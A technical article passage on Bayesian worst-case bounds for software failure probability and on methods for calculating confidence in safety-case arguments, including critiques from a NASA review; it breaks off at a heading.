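A simple approximation follows from the formula. When *d* is small, the worst *z* is about 1/*n* above *q*. A system that much worse than the claim survives *n* demands about 1/*e* times as often as a system with a pfd of *q*, where *e* is 2.718, because (1 − 1/n)ⁿ approaches 1/*e* as *n* grows. After the update, the odds on *z* against *q* are therefore about *d*/(1 − *d*) times 1/*e*. Multiplying these odds by the extra failure probability of 1/*n* gives the excess over the claim:

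bound ≈ q + d / ((1 − d)en)

For the claim of 0.0005 at 99% confidence, this approximation gives 0.000574 after 50 demands and 0.000504 after 1,000, which almost exactly match the table. It is poor for very short records, giving 0.0042 after one demand when the true bound is 0.0030. It is always too high, so it is itself a valid bound. It also agrees with an example in the 2024 position paper, where Bishop and colleagues start with 80% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁵ and say it takes 1,000 accident-free demands to bring the bound down to 10⁻⁴. The approximation gives 1.02 × 10⁻⁴.

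If the claimed accident probability *q* is one in a billion per flight, the doubt term stops dominating the bound once it falls to *q*, after about d / ((1 − d)eq) safe flights. That is 41 million flights at 90% confidence, 3.7 million at 99% and about 370,000 at 99.9%. The bound is then still twice the claimed figure. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) puts the Airbus A320 series' total flights at over 62 million, and suggests that a new type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification. After 1,000 safe flights, the bound at 99% confidence is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, about 3,700 times the claimed figure.

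The safety case is still useful. An observer with only a record of 1,000 safe flights would put the chance of failure on the next one at about one in 1,000, by the rule that Littlewood and Strigini used for test hours. Being 99% confident in the claim makes the bound about 270 times lower. A stricter claim held with the same confidence would make a noticeable difference only after several hundred thousand flights.

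### Why the bound stops at the claim

This method never brings the bound below *q*, however long the safe record. The assessor said only that the pfd was probably no higher than *q*, which allows a pfd of exactly *q*. The worst-case prior puts all of the favourable belief at that value, so the bound in the table can approach 0.0005 but never fall below it.

Bishop and colleagues thought this too conservative, since most people would take a very long safe record as evidence of a very low pfd. The assessor could address this by stating a second, smaller figure and their confidence that the pfd is below it. This works mathematically, but that confidence would be very small, and experts are bad at judging very small probabilities.

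The other remedy is to give some probability, α, to the software having no faults at all. Bishop and colleagues expect experts to find this more natural. If a program does something simple, has a simple design and has passed formal verification, an engineer might well think there is a fair chance that it has no faults. An engineer who considers a program too complex to be perfect would find it much harder to justify believing that its pfd is tiny but not zero.

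The worst-case prior now has three points, with probability α at zero, 1 − *d* − α at *q* and *d* at *z*. A fault-free program never fails on a demand, so the probability that the program is fault-free grows with each success. The next table shows the bound for the same claim of 0.0005 at 99% confidence. In the last three columns, α is part of the 99%, so the stated confidence in the claim does not change.

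| Safe demands | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010495 | 0.010445 | 0.010245 | 0.010045 |
| 50 | 0.000573 | 0.000521 | 0.000318 | 0.000118 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 | 0.000423 | 0.000189 | 0.000032 |

With α at 0.9, an assessor can claim a pfd one-tenth of the original figure after 1,000 safe demands. By then, the probability that the software has no faults has risen from 90% to about 94%. With α at 0.1, it has risen from 10% to about 15%. Given enough safe demands, this probability approaches 1 from any starting value above zero, and the bound approaches zero.

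The number of demands needed can be very large, though. The belief at *q* fades only after about 1/*q* demands, because a system with that pfd is likely to survive any shorter run. That means a few thousand demands for a claim of 0.0005, but billions for a claim of one in a billion. Until then, a 90% chance of perfection lowers the smallest bound the assessor can reach by about a factor of ten.

### What a fallback claim adds

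A fallback claim lowers the bound only early in operation. If the assessor can rule out any pfd above some value *w*, then *z* cannot be higher than *w*. Without the fallback, the worst *z* after *n* safe demands is about 1/*n*. The fallback therefore helps only while 1/*n* is greater than *w*, which is for about the first 1/*w* demands. After that, the safe record alone puts the worst *z* below *w*.

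The earlier example had 90% confidence in a main claim of 10⁻⁷ and, if that was false, 99% confidence in a fallback of 10⁻⁴. Applying the worst-case method to it gives these figures:

| Safe demands | Bound without the fallback | Bound with the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

By 10,000 demands, the fallback makes no difference. Strigini described this pattern to a working group on dependable computing in June 2025, and *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) argues for fallback claims on the same grounds. The temporary benefit is still worth having because it comes when the operators know least about the system.

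Developers can also combine several fallbacks, each claiming less than the one before but with more confidence. In their 2024 slides, Bishop and colleagues recommend this over pairing a single fallback with a stricter main claim, which would still leave a long wait to reach the desired level of risk. By the 1/*w* rule, a fallback of 10⁻² is useful for about the first 100 demands and one of 10⁻⁴ for about the first 10,000, so the weakest claims matter early on and are the first to stop being useful.

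### Starting with a small fleet

An airline or a regulator usually needs to know whether a fleet will get through the next year without an accident. This requires a separate calculation from the bound for the next flight, because the worst-case prior for one flight differs from the one for a million flights.

Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, sets out the problem for software that may have no faults. If *p* is the probability that it has none and *f* is its pfd if it has some, the chance of surviving *n* demands is

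p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

The first term does not depend on *n*, so an assessor who is 90% sure that the software has no faults can be at least 90% sure that it will not fail during the whole life of an aircraft type. On these figures, one aircraft type in ten can be expected to have faulty software, so the second term matters as well.

Rushby relies on a worst-case analysis by Strigini and Povyakalo. He reports that when *p* is above 0.9, the chance of survival is "well above" *p* as long as the type has safely completed more than a tenth of the *n* flights. The gain is smaller than that wording suggests, since with *p* at 0.9 and exactly a tenth of the flights completed, the worst-case chance is about 93%. Test flights make up far less than a tenth of a type's lifetime flights.

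The evidence available before an aircraft type enters service may be enough for a period shorter than its whole lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* points out that the regulator at first needs confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass safely, they add to the evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

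Suppose again that an assessor is 90% sure the software has no faults, can say nothing about how bad any faults might be, and has seen 1,000 safe test flights. By the same worst-case method, the chance of surviving another 1,000 flights is at least 97.4%. This minimum is about 99% for the next 290 flights but barely more than 90% for the next 100 million. An operator who accepts a 1% risk of an accident in each stage could therefore make each stage a little under 30% as long as all the operation before it.

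*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses this reasoning to plan deployment, with self-driving vehicles as the example. It calculates a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation over which the risk of a mishap stays below a level the decision-maker has accepted. Mishap-free operation extends the horizon. A typical claim would be that a fleet has a 90% probability of having no accidents caused by its self-driving functions over the next year. An insurer or a regulator could use this claim, although it is far more modest than claiming that the vehicles are as safe as good human drivers. Establishing that would take an impractical amount of road testing.

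The horizon is a quantity of driving, so how long it lasts depends on the size of the fleet. A horizon of a million kilometres lasts a year for 50 vehicles that each drive 20,000 kilometres a year, but six months for 100 such vehicles. Bishop and colleagues analyse test fleets of constant size, fleets that grow steadily, rising production rates and the retirement of a vehicle type. Their method lets a manufacturer limit fleet growth so that vehicles do not use up the horizon faster than safe driving extends it.

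Starting with a small fleet does not by itself reduce the chance that a badly flawed type will eventually have an accident, because a fleet that travels the same total distance will meet the same dangerous circumstances sooner or later. But fewer vehicles are in use when the flaw appears, and operators have more time to see it coming. The definition of a mishap therefore matters. Bishop and colleagues allow it to include potential accidents, such as a vehicle leaving its assigned safety limits, and an operator who stops the fleet after one of these may prevent the accident. The wider definition also makes mishaps more frequent, so a clean record is harder to achieve.

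### When the assumptions weaken

Like the statistical tests described earlier, all these results assume that past use represents future use and that operators notice every failure. They also assume that the system does not change and that demands are independent, each with the same chance of failure. If operators notice only half of failures, a clean record of 1,000 demands provides about as much evidence as 500 demands under perfect monitoring, and the excess over the claim doubles. The other assumptions are harder to relax, and several recent papers extend the method to deal with them.

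*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* extends the analysis to records with any mix of successes and failures, and gives the worst-case chance of surviving any number of future demands. Its examples compare an ordinary Bayesian assessor, who starts by treating every pfd as equally likely, with a conservative one, who states only how much of that belief falls into each of three bands. To be 99% sure of surviving the next 46 demands, the ordinary assessor needs 4,602 safe demands and the conservative one needs 46,861. The required totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320 demands with one failure in the record, and to 13,855 and 75,760 with two.

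A failure can also reduce the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, and no later success will raise it. If the assessor has stated only one bound and the confidence in it, all the favourable belief might rest on the software being perfect. That belief helps while there are no failures, but one failure disproves it, and the worst remaining possibility is that the software nearly always fails. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence beforehand that the software is very reliable even if it is not perfect.

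The type of failure can also affect how much further evidence is needed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. In their example, an assessor has seen about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in a bound on the error rate, and then one error. If the log does not record the type of error, a calculation that ignores the distinction requires about 10¹⁰ further correct decisions to restore the 95% confidence. If the log records the type and the calculation uses it, about 10¹³ are required. If the assessor also cannot rule out that a good monitor would never make that type of error, no number of further correct decisions can restore the 95% confidence.

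An assessor who applies a worst-case method to a crude log may therefore wrongly believe that the result is cautious. The result is guaranteed to be cautious only for the evidence and statistical model used in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the worst case for every possible combination of error types and using the lowest answer. Distinguishing between error types makes no difference when there have been no errors.

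Demands on a vehicle come in clusters. A long dry summer, for example, may pass without the conditions that cause trouble. Salako and Muhammad let the assessor put some probability on successes and failures being correlated in this way. Their most surprising result is that, as safe demands accumulate, the guaranteed confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. This happens because a very long run of successes can be more likely for an unsafe system that has had a lasting spell of easy conditions than for one that fails rarely and at random. The fall begins later if the assessor is more confident that outcomes are independent and that the original claim is true. In practice, a long record from one season or one set of routes may be worth much less than its length suggests, and operators would do better to vary the conditions than to add distance.

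Strictly, a software update resets the count of safe demands to zero, and Salako and Muhammad say that their results apply only between significant updates or changes of environment. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) tries to keep some of the old evidence when a vehicle moves to a new operating domain. In its example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence in the safety claim and 90% confidence in the assumption that connects the two domains, because adverse scenarios are rarer in the new one (9% against 14%). After 200 safe scenarios in the new domain, the guaranteed confidence is 84.4% with no earlier record and 89.9% with 1,000 safe scenarios from the old domain. More evidence from the old domain would barely raise it further, because the assessor's initial beliefs, including the doubt about whether the old domain is a fair guide to the new one, limit how much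 confidence that evidence can add.

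## The case for calculating confidence through the argument

Every worst-case bound so far has started from a stated confidence in the claim, which somebody has to supply. An assessor can read the whole safety case and estimate that confidence directly, but a safety case may contain hundreds of claims and pieces of evidence, and few people can weigh them all at once. Some researchers therefore want assessors to judge each piece of evidence and each step of reasoning separately, and to calculate confidence in the top claim from those judgements. This proposal is separate from adding doubt to the risk figure. An engineer could accept the formula for the worst-case bound and still prefer to judge *d* directly, and someone who calculates confidence step by step need not convert it into a risk.

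Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, want to calculate confidence in an argument to see how much its conclusion depends on each piece of evidence, compare it with other arguments, and help decide when to stop working on it. Standards demand less evidence for equipment whose failure would do less harm, and a confidence figure would give developers a rational way to choose what to leave out. Expressing confidence only in words can cause misunderstandings. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite the *Challenger* accident, where numbers misled managers who relied on risk estimates that understated what they did not know. In Assurance 2.0, their approach to building assurance cases, developers therefore calculate confidence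 only after checking the logic and answering objections.

### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is small enough to try several methods on. Developers claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as debugging routines that they switched off before release. Experience shows that a fault can bring such code back into use, with unpredictable results. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%.

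The simplest method is to multiply the two figures, which gives 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. This is the probability that both lines of evidence are right, if they are independent.

A more cautious method adds the doubts. Here they are 5% and 10%, so the total doubt is at most 15% and the confidence is at least 85%. Mathematicians call this a union bound. The chance that at least one of several things is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, because any overlap between the doubts only makes the true total smaller. The method therefore works for any set of claims, whereas multiplying the confidences requires the extra assumption that the claims are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby correctly describe the method as a more conservative calculation that "applies with correlated claims", and note that it is the same as the Fréchet lower bound, though their wording might suggest that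 it is only for claims known to be correlated.

Both methods give low confidence for long arguments. If a conclusion needs ten independent subclaims, each held with 99% confidence, multiplying gives about 90% confidence in the conclusion. With a hundred subclaims, it gives about 37%. Adding the doubts gives 90% for ten subclaims and 0% for a hundred. To be 99% confident in a conclusion that needs a hundred subclaims, an assessor would have to be about 99.99% confident in each.

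Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend both methods for general use, as they once did. They found that confidence in the top claim always came out very low and hardly depended on how the argument was organized. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports the same problem and suggests supporting a claim with several diverse sub-arguments.

A low figure can be correct. If a system is safe only when a hundred independent conditions are all true, and each has a 1% chance of being false, then confidence in its safety should be about 37%. In the small example, though, testing alone gave 95% confidence, and adding a successful static analysis reduced it to 85.5%. The developers meant the analysis as further support for the same claim, but the calculation wrongly treats it as another thing that could go wrong.

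### Matching the calculation to the argument

In Bloomfield and Rushby's new method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several subclaims. When two lines of evidence independently support the same claim, the claim lacks support only if both fail, so the assessor multiplies the doubts. In the example, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which leaves 99.5% confidence.

Independence matters much more when either subclaim is enough than when both must be true. If both had to be true, confidence would lie between 85% and 90% however the subclaims were connected. If either is enough, the doubt could be anything from zero to 5%, and 5% is ten times the calculated figure. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assuming independence can cause larger errors when confidence is low. With two subclaims at 49%, the method gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. That range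 is wider in percentage points, but the doubt is at most about twice the calculated 26%. A tenfold error in a small doubt is worse for the worst-case bound, because the bound multiplies the doubt by *w*.

The method also includes a side-claim that the two lines are diverse and independent. With 90% confidence in this side-claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 0.9 and get about 89.5%, which is again lower than testing alone. This seems too harsh, because even if the two lines overlapped completely, the testing would still justify 95%, as their own lower bound for overlapping evidence shows. Giving that outcome a 10% weight makes the total 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

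For an argument that divides the possibilities among separate cases, they use a weighted average. Suppose one hazard alone accounts for 60% of the risk, another alone for 30%, and everything else for 10%. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the average weighted by share of risk is 90.5%. Multiplying the three confidence figures gives 68.4%. The average is appropriate if exactly one of the cases will arise and the question is whether the system will cope with it. If the top claim is that the system can cope with all of them, the average is too high, because a single false subclaim makes the top claim false.

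### Belief networks and unassigned belief

A Bayesian belief network (BBN) is a diagram of uncertain statements. Each statement has a table that gives its probability for every true-or-false combination of the statements it depends on. A claim that depends on ten others would need a table with 1,024 rows, so analysts usually generate the table from a few parameters. A "noisy-or" table, for example, assumes that any one supporting claim can be enough to establish the conclusion, but that each link from a supporting claim to the conclusion might fail. If both links in the small argument are 95% reliable, testing contributes 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and static analysis contributes 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The remaining doubts, 0.0975 and 0.145, multiply to about 0.014, which leaves 98.6% confidence in the conclusion.

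Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, used such a network to look for weak points. In their example, tests and formal verification support the claim that a system is fit for use, with 80% confidence in the tests and 70% in the verification. After allowing for imperfect links, confidence in the claim is about 86%. They then varied one input at a time and found that confidence in the tests had the largest effect. Setting it to 0% lowered confidence in the claim to 49%, and setting it to 100% raised confidence in the claim to 95%, so better tests would help most. They acknowledge that the analysis does not show which input is easiest to improve or what happens when several change together.

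Guiochet and colleagues also applied the model to a rehabilitation robot, in a network of 65 nodes. Only two of the network's arguments offered alternative support for a claim, and the rest relied on their subclaims together. If other safety cases are similar, developers will rarely be able to multiply doubts. For the more common kind of argument, they designed their own formula and chose it because it produced the trends they wanted in simulations, which is a weak basis for a formula that covers most of the network.

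In ordinary probability, 95% confidence in a claim implies a 5% chance that it is false. Dempster–Shafer theory allows an assessor to leave some belief uncommitted. Someone might give 0.2 to an indicator light being on and 0.5 to its being off, and leave 0.3 uncommitted for lack of evidence. In the small argument, testing could provide 95% belief and static analysis 90%, with the rest uncommitted. The theory's standard rule for combining independent evidence then gives 99.5% belief and leaves 0.5% uncommitted. Multiplying the doubts also gives 0.5%, but here the 0.5% represents a lack of evidence rather than evidence against the claim. An assessor calculating a worst-case bound still has to count it as doubt.

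Subjective logic also divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and it connects these to amounts of evidence. With *r* observations for a claim and *s* against it, the usual formulas are

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

95% belief with no disbelief corresponds to 38 favourable observations, and 90% to 18. Pooling them, an operation called cumulative fusion, gives 56 observations, which correspond to 96.6% belief and 3.4% uncertainty. If the assessor splits that uncertainty evenly, the probability of the claim is 57/58, the value given by the (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods.

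| Method | How it treats the two lines of evidence | Confidence or belief | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding doubts | Both must be right | At least 85% | Up to 15% |
| Multiplying confidences | Both must be right, independently | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| Subjective logic, cumulative fusion | They form one larger sample | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Bayesian network, noisy-or with 95% links | Either can be enough, but links may fail | 98.6% | 1.4% |
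| Multiplying doubts, or Dempster–Shafer | Either is enough, independently | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The same two judgements can therefore give a doubt of 0.5% or 15%, depending on the method. Much of this difference comes from the methods' assumptions about the evidence, so an assessor who knows how the two lines of evidence relate can rule out some methods. But pooling observations and multiplying doubts are both meant for independent support for one claim, and their answers differ by a factor of seven. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, warn that such methods can produce implausible results, a problem that a NASA review examined in detail. They would not rely on any of these methods without strong evidence that the figures are trustworthy. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), anyone who uses a Bayesian network must also defend the side-claim that the network is a valid model of the argument.

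### Two lines of argument with a shared assumption

Engineers have long used different designs side by side so that one can work when another fails. Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* examines whether different arguments can protect a claim in the same way. A former UK defence standard suggested supporting a claim with both a logical proof and statistical testing. If each of these "legs" justified 90% confidence and the two were independent, together they would justify 99%.

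The legs can fail together, though. In the small argument, suppose the tests and the static analysis both covered only the source code, and there is a 3% chance that the compiler added unreachable code, which both legs would miss. If the other doubts about the two legs are independent, the combined doubt is about 3.1%, six times the 0.5% calculated earlier. Better testing or analysis of the source code could not bring it below 3%.

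Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied this problem in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, using a Bayesian network for a safety system whose probability of failure on demand should be below 10⁻³. In the first leg of the argument, the system passes a series of tests, and an "oracle" decides whether each output is correct. In the second, engineers verify the program against its specification. The oracle could be wrong, and so could the specification. These doubts are probably connected, because an engineer who misunderstands what the system should do may make the same mistake in both.

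Most users of such networks enter particular numbers and read off the result. Littlewood and Wright instead derived a formula with 12 adjustable parameters to see which beliefs made the second leg useful. They focused on the best outcome, in which the system passes every test and the verification succeeds. They also made two deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that a wrong oracle reports every test as passed and that any program passes verification against a wrong specification.

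In one example that they considered reasonably plausible, adding the verification leg cut the doubt to a third of that left by testing alone. An independent leg worth 90% confidence would have cut it to a tenth, because the doubts could then be multiplied. The smaller reduction may still justify adding the leg.

They also found that a completely successful second leg can reduce confidence, and their assumptions suggest how. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the specification is right but thinks that, if it is, the program has only a 10% chance of being free of faults. The probability that the specification is right and a perfect verification process succeeds is then 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. Since any program passes against a wrong specification, the probability that the specification is wrong and verification succeeds is 0.05. Successful verification therefore raises the chance that the specification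 is wrong from 5% to 0.05/0.145, or about 34%. If the oracle came from the same specification, the test results lose much of their value too.

Such a success is suspicious because the assessor thought it unlikely. An assessor who expected the program to have no faults would learn much less about the specification from the same success. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts would hold beliefs that lead to this result. But the result shows that a method can be wrong if it always raises confidence when new evidence is favourable.

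### Doubt from the steps, and data from operation

Even perfect evidence does not guarantee the conclusion, because the reasoning may be flawed. Some earlier methods based on subjective logic assumed that splitting a claim into subclaims added no doubt. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. For each step, the assessor gives one opinion about the conclusion if the premises are true and another if they are false. The calculation then combines these with the opinion about the premises.

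Herd and colleagues' example has seven claims and three pieces of evidence. They gave every step 95% belief and 5% uncertainty if its premises are true, and complete disbelief if they are false. With total belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim was still only 86%, and the other 14% was uncertainty from the steps. With more realistic evidence, belief fell to 74%, with 5% disbelief and 21% uncertainty. The 95% is illustrative, but the example shows that better evidence alone cannot remove doubt about an argument's steps. An assessor must also supply two opinions for every step, which Herd and colleagues admit becomes a burden as arguments grow. They also admit that developers often break the method's assumption of independent evidence, for example by calculating several measures from the same dataset.

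Conditions can change after an assessor has calculated confidence in a safety argument. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Kelly, Heinemann and Zacchi (2026) update confidence during operation. Their example is a system that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives about 95.6% belief in the claim about its performance. They added some uncertainty because the test data might be poor. A monitor then checks groups of ten video frames and records a violation when the system misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame.

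A standard Bayesian update would count good and bad frames, and a group with nine good frames and one bad one could therefore raise confidence in a claim that started below 90%. The four researchers consider this unsafe, so their method adds a penalty that moves belief to disbelief as soon as a violation occurs. In simulations, belief dropped after violations and recovered slowly.

This is a sensible way to trigger an inspection, but the result is no longer a probability in the ordinary sense, so an assessor could not use it as 1 − *d* in the worst-case bound. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, which is doubtful when a vehicle drives past the same roadworks. Because the simulator supplied the position of every cone, a vehicle on a real road would need another way to identify what its detector had missed.

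### How much work the methods need

In a survey, practitioners named extra effort as a major barrier to using these methods. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated that effort for a Bayesian network, a Dempster–Shafer method and their own method, Certus. Certus users describe belief in words, on nine levels from "reject" to "certain", and write rules for combining these levels. Six published arguments, including one for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system, averaged 370 nodes. Diemert and Weber based their main comparison on an idealized argument of about that size, with 226 claims and 132 pieces of evidence.

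| Method | Decisions if users set every step by hand | Decisions with defaults for 80% of cases | Hours with defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

To calculate the hours, Diemert and Weber chose times by intuition, allowing five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step. With these times, judging the evidence takes 11 of the 13 or 14 hours for Certus and the Bayesian network. The Dempster–Shafer method takes longer mainly because it needs two judgements about each piece of evidence. If the second judgement took no extra time, the total would fall to about 15 hours. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer one method over another. Diemert also works for a company that sells tools for managing assurance cases, as the paper discloses.

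Even 26 hours would be a small part of the work on a major safety case. But five minutes is very little time to judge a whole test campaign, and at half an hour for each piece of evidence, the Bayesian network would take about 69 hours. The estimates are also low because software fills in most of the settings for the steps, such as giving every subclaim equal weight in the Bayesian network. An assessor who accepts those defaults saves time by not examining how each subclaim bears on the conclusion, but Herd and colleagues' seven-claim example shows how much doubt can come from the steps.

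## The case against confidence figures

The hours spent on a confidence figure matter little if the figure is wrong. In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined all the proposals they could find, which came to twelve methods from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian belief networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a close relative, and one used a weighted average. They concluded that, without much stronger evidence, nobody could justify relying on any of these methods to decide whether a critical system should enter service.

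They criticize the calculation that carries confidence from the evidence up through the steps of an argument. They do not claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong. Their criticisms do not affect the law of total probability, so a reader could accept all of them and still use the worst-case bound.

### What the proposers had tested

Papers on five of the methods suggested that the method would help analysts assess arguments more accurately. But for ten of the twelve methods, the only support was an example with a plausible answer or a claim that the mathematics was sound. One paper listed four desirable properties of its theory. For example, if all the premises have the same grade, the conclusion gets that grade too. Graydon and Holloway replied that a simple average has the same four properties but gives different figures, so the properties can't be used to tell which figures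 are right.

Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski had run the only experiment, with 31 Master's students. Each student judged five simple arguments on a scale of verbal categories, and the method's answers typically differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 categories. When students judged the same argument twice, their answers differed by almost as much. Graydon and Holloway found this evidence encouraging but weak. Cyra and Górski had used the same answers to set the method's parameters, so some of the agreement came from that fitting, and the students may have judged the arguments wrongly.

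The other test was a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation of a method. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed. The survey measured the experts' opinion of the method, and nobody checked whether the method's results were accurate.

### A failed proof among twenty-one hazards

Graydon and Holloway then tried to make each method give an absurd answer. They reproduced the proposers' own example, then varied it while keeping the same kinds of weights and rules, so that nobody could say they had misused the method. They succeeded with nine of the twelve. They could not test the other three this way, because the papers had no usable example to start from. One of these was the model by Guiochet and colleagues described earlier. Graydon and Holloway could not replicate an example from it, but they found that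 its formula for subclaims that are all needed contradicted its own table of values.

One counterexample concerns a Dempster–Shafer method by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues. The analyst divides belief about each piece of evidence into sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, which add up to 1. If a claim covers several hazards, its score is a weighted average of their scores, and Ayoub and colleagues weighted the hazards equally. They stated no exact test for accepting an argument, but rejected one because its uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency.

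Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards. Formal verification supports the claim that the developers have eliminated the first 20, with a sufficiency of 0.8 for each. For the last hazard, the developers claim a probability below one in a million. A fault tree analysis supports this with 0.7 sufficiency, 0.1 insufficiency and 0.2 uncertainty, and testing supports it with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Dempster's rule adds the products that favour the claim and divides by one minus the products that conflict:

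(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.66 / 0.81 ≈ 0.815

The score for the whole system is then (20 × 0.8 + 0.815)/21, or 0.801.

Suppose that someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof does not show what it was meant to. The sufficiency for that hazard drops to 0.05 and the insufficiency rises to 0.9. The score for the system becomes (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815)/21, or 0.765, with an uncertainty of only 0.096. The argument is still acceptable by Ayoub and colleagues' standard.

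In another variant, all the proofs are good, but operating records show that the last hazard occurs far more often than the developers claimed. Combining these records with the other evidence cuts the score for that hazard from 0.815 to 0.326, but the score for the system falls only from 0.801 to 0.777. Yet the records are strong evidence against the top claim, which is that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard.

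Someone may use a high confidence score as a reason not to investigate a failed test or proof, when good safety practice is to find out why it failed before deciding to overlook it. Graydon and Holloway found that six of the methods let good evidence for one claim hide missing or contrary evidence in this way.

### Counting the same hazards differently

Another counterexample shows that a score can depend on how the analysts divide up the hazards. Shuichiro Yamamoto's method rates claims from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied) and takes weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with ten hazards. Nine of them have ratings of 2. The only evidence about the tenth is the opinion of the responsible engineer, who thinks the protection is probably inadequate, so its rating is −1. With equal weights, the rating for the hazards together is

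(9 × 2 − 1) / 10 = 1.7

The claim that the list of hazards is complete has a rating of 2. Averaging the two ratings gives 1.85 for the system's safety, close to "strongly satisfied".

Suppose the analysts instead describe the first nine hazards as one broad hazard. The system and the evidence are unchanged, but the rating for the hazards becomes (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5, and the rating for the system becomes (2 + 0.5)/2, or 1.25, which is closer to "satisfied". A developer could therefore raise the score by splitting the hazards that were under control.

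Graydon and Holloway made the same change to the Ayoub example with the failed proof, merging the first 19 hazards into one. They reported that sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079, which would make the argument unacceptable. That figure appears to be a mistake, because it comes from dividing the total by 21 when only three hazards remain. Dividing by three gives a sufficiency of 0.555 and an uncertainty of about 0.075, so the method would still accept the argument despite the failed proof. The way analysts count hazards therefore matters less in this example than the NASA report says.

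### Other ways to get an absurd answer

The table gives four more of Graydon and Holloway's results.

| Type of method | Change to the example | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network built from a standard pattern | Confidence that the hazard list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | 90.0% confidence in safety | 86.4% |
| Dempster–Shafer with weights | Confidence that one of four safety requirements is met falls from very high to very low | 98.8% of belief on "very high confidence" | 97.3% |
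| Bayesian network using weighted averages | Engineers observe a critical airspeed probe failing too often | "High" confidence | "Medium" confidence |
| Subjective logic | The software's proof becomes stronger, but it fails a test | 94% belief in safety | 90% |

The first result is the hardest to defend, because someone who completely distrusts the hazard analysis has no reason to be 86% confident that the system is safe. The network's output barely depends on confidence in the hazard list, rising by only about 0.4 percentage points for every ten points of confidence.

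Two other methods fail because they lose information that matters. One method is based on four questions about a hazard log, including whether records show that staff attended workshops and whether there is information on their competence. Two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence could get top marks. The other uses a network that treats the frequency and severity of failures separately. Graydon and Holloway tested it on two systems with the same four frequencies and the same four severities. The worst failures are rare in the first system, while the worst failure is the most frequent in the second. The expected harm is about a million times greater in the second system, but the network gives both the same rating.

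Their complaint about Cyra and Górski's method is less convincing. That method multiplies beliefs, so an assessor with high or very high confidence about most of 20 hazards, and certainty about the rest, ends up with very low confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway call this implausible, but if safety requires adequate protection against all 20 hazards, small doubts should add up, as they did for the hundred subclaims in the previous section. A fairer criticism is that the method can give the same verdict when there is almost no evidence that one hazard is under control and certainty that the others are, even though an engineer would respond very differently to the two situations.

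### Bloomfield and Rushby's answer

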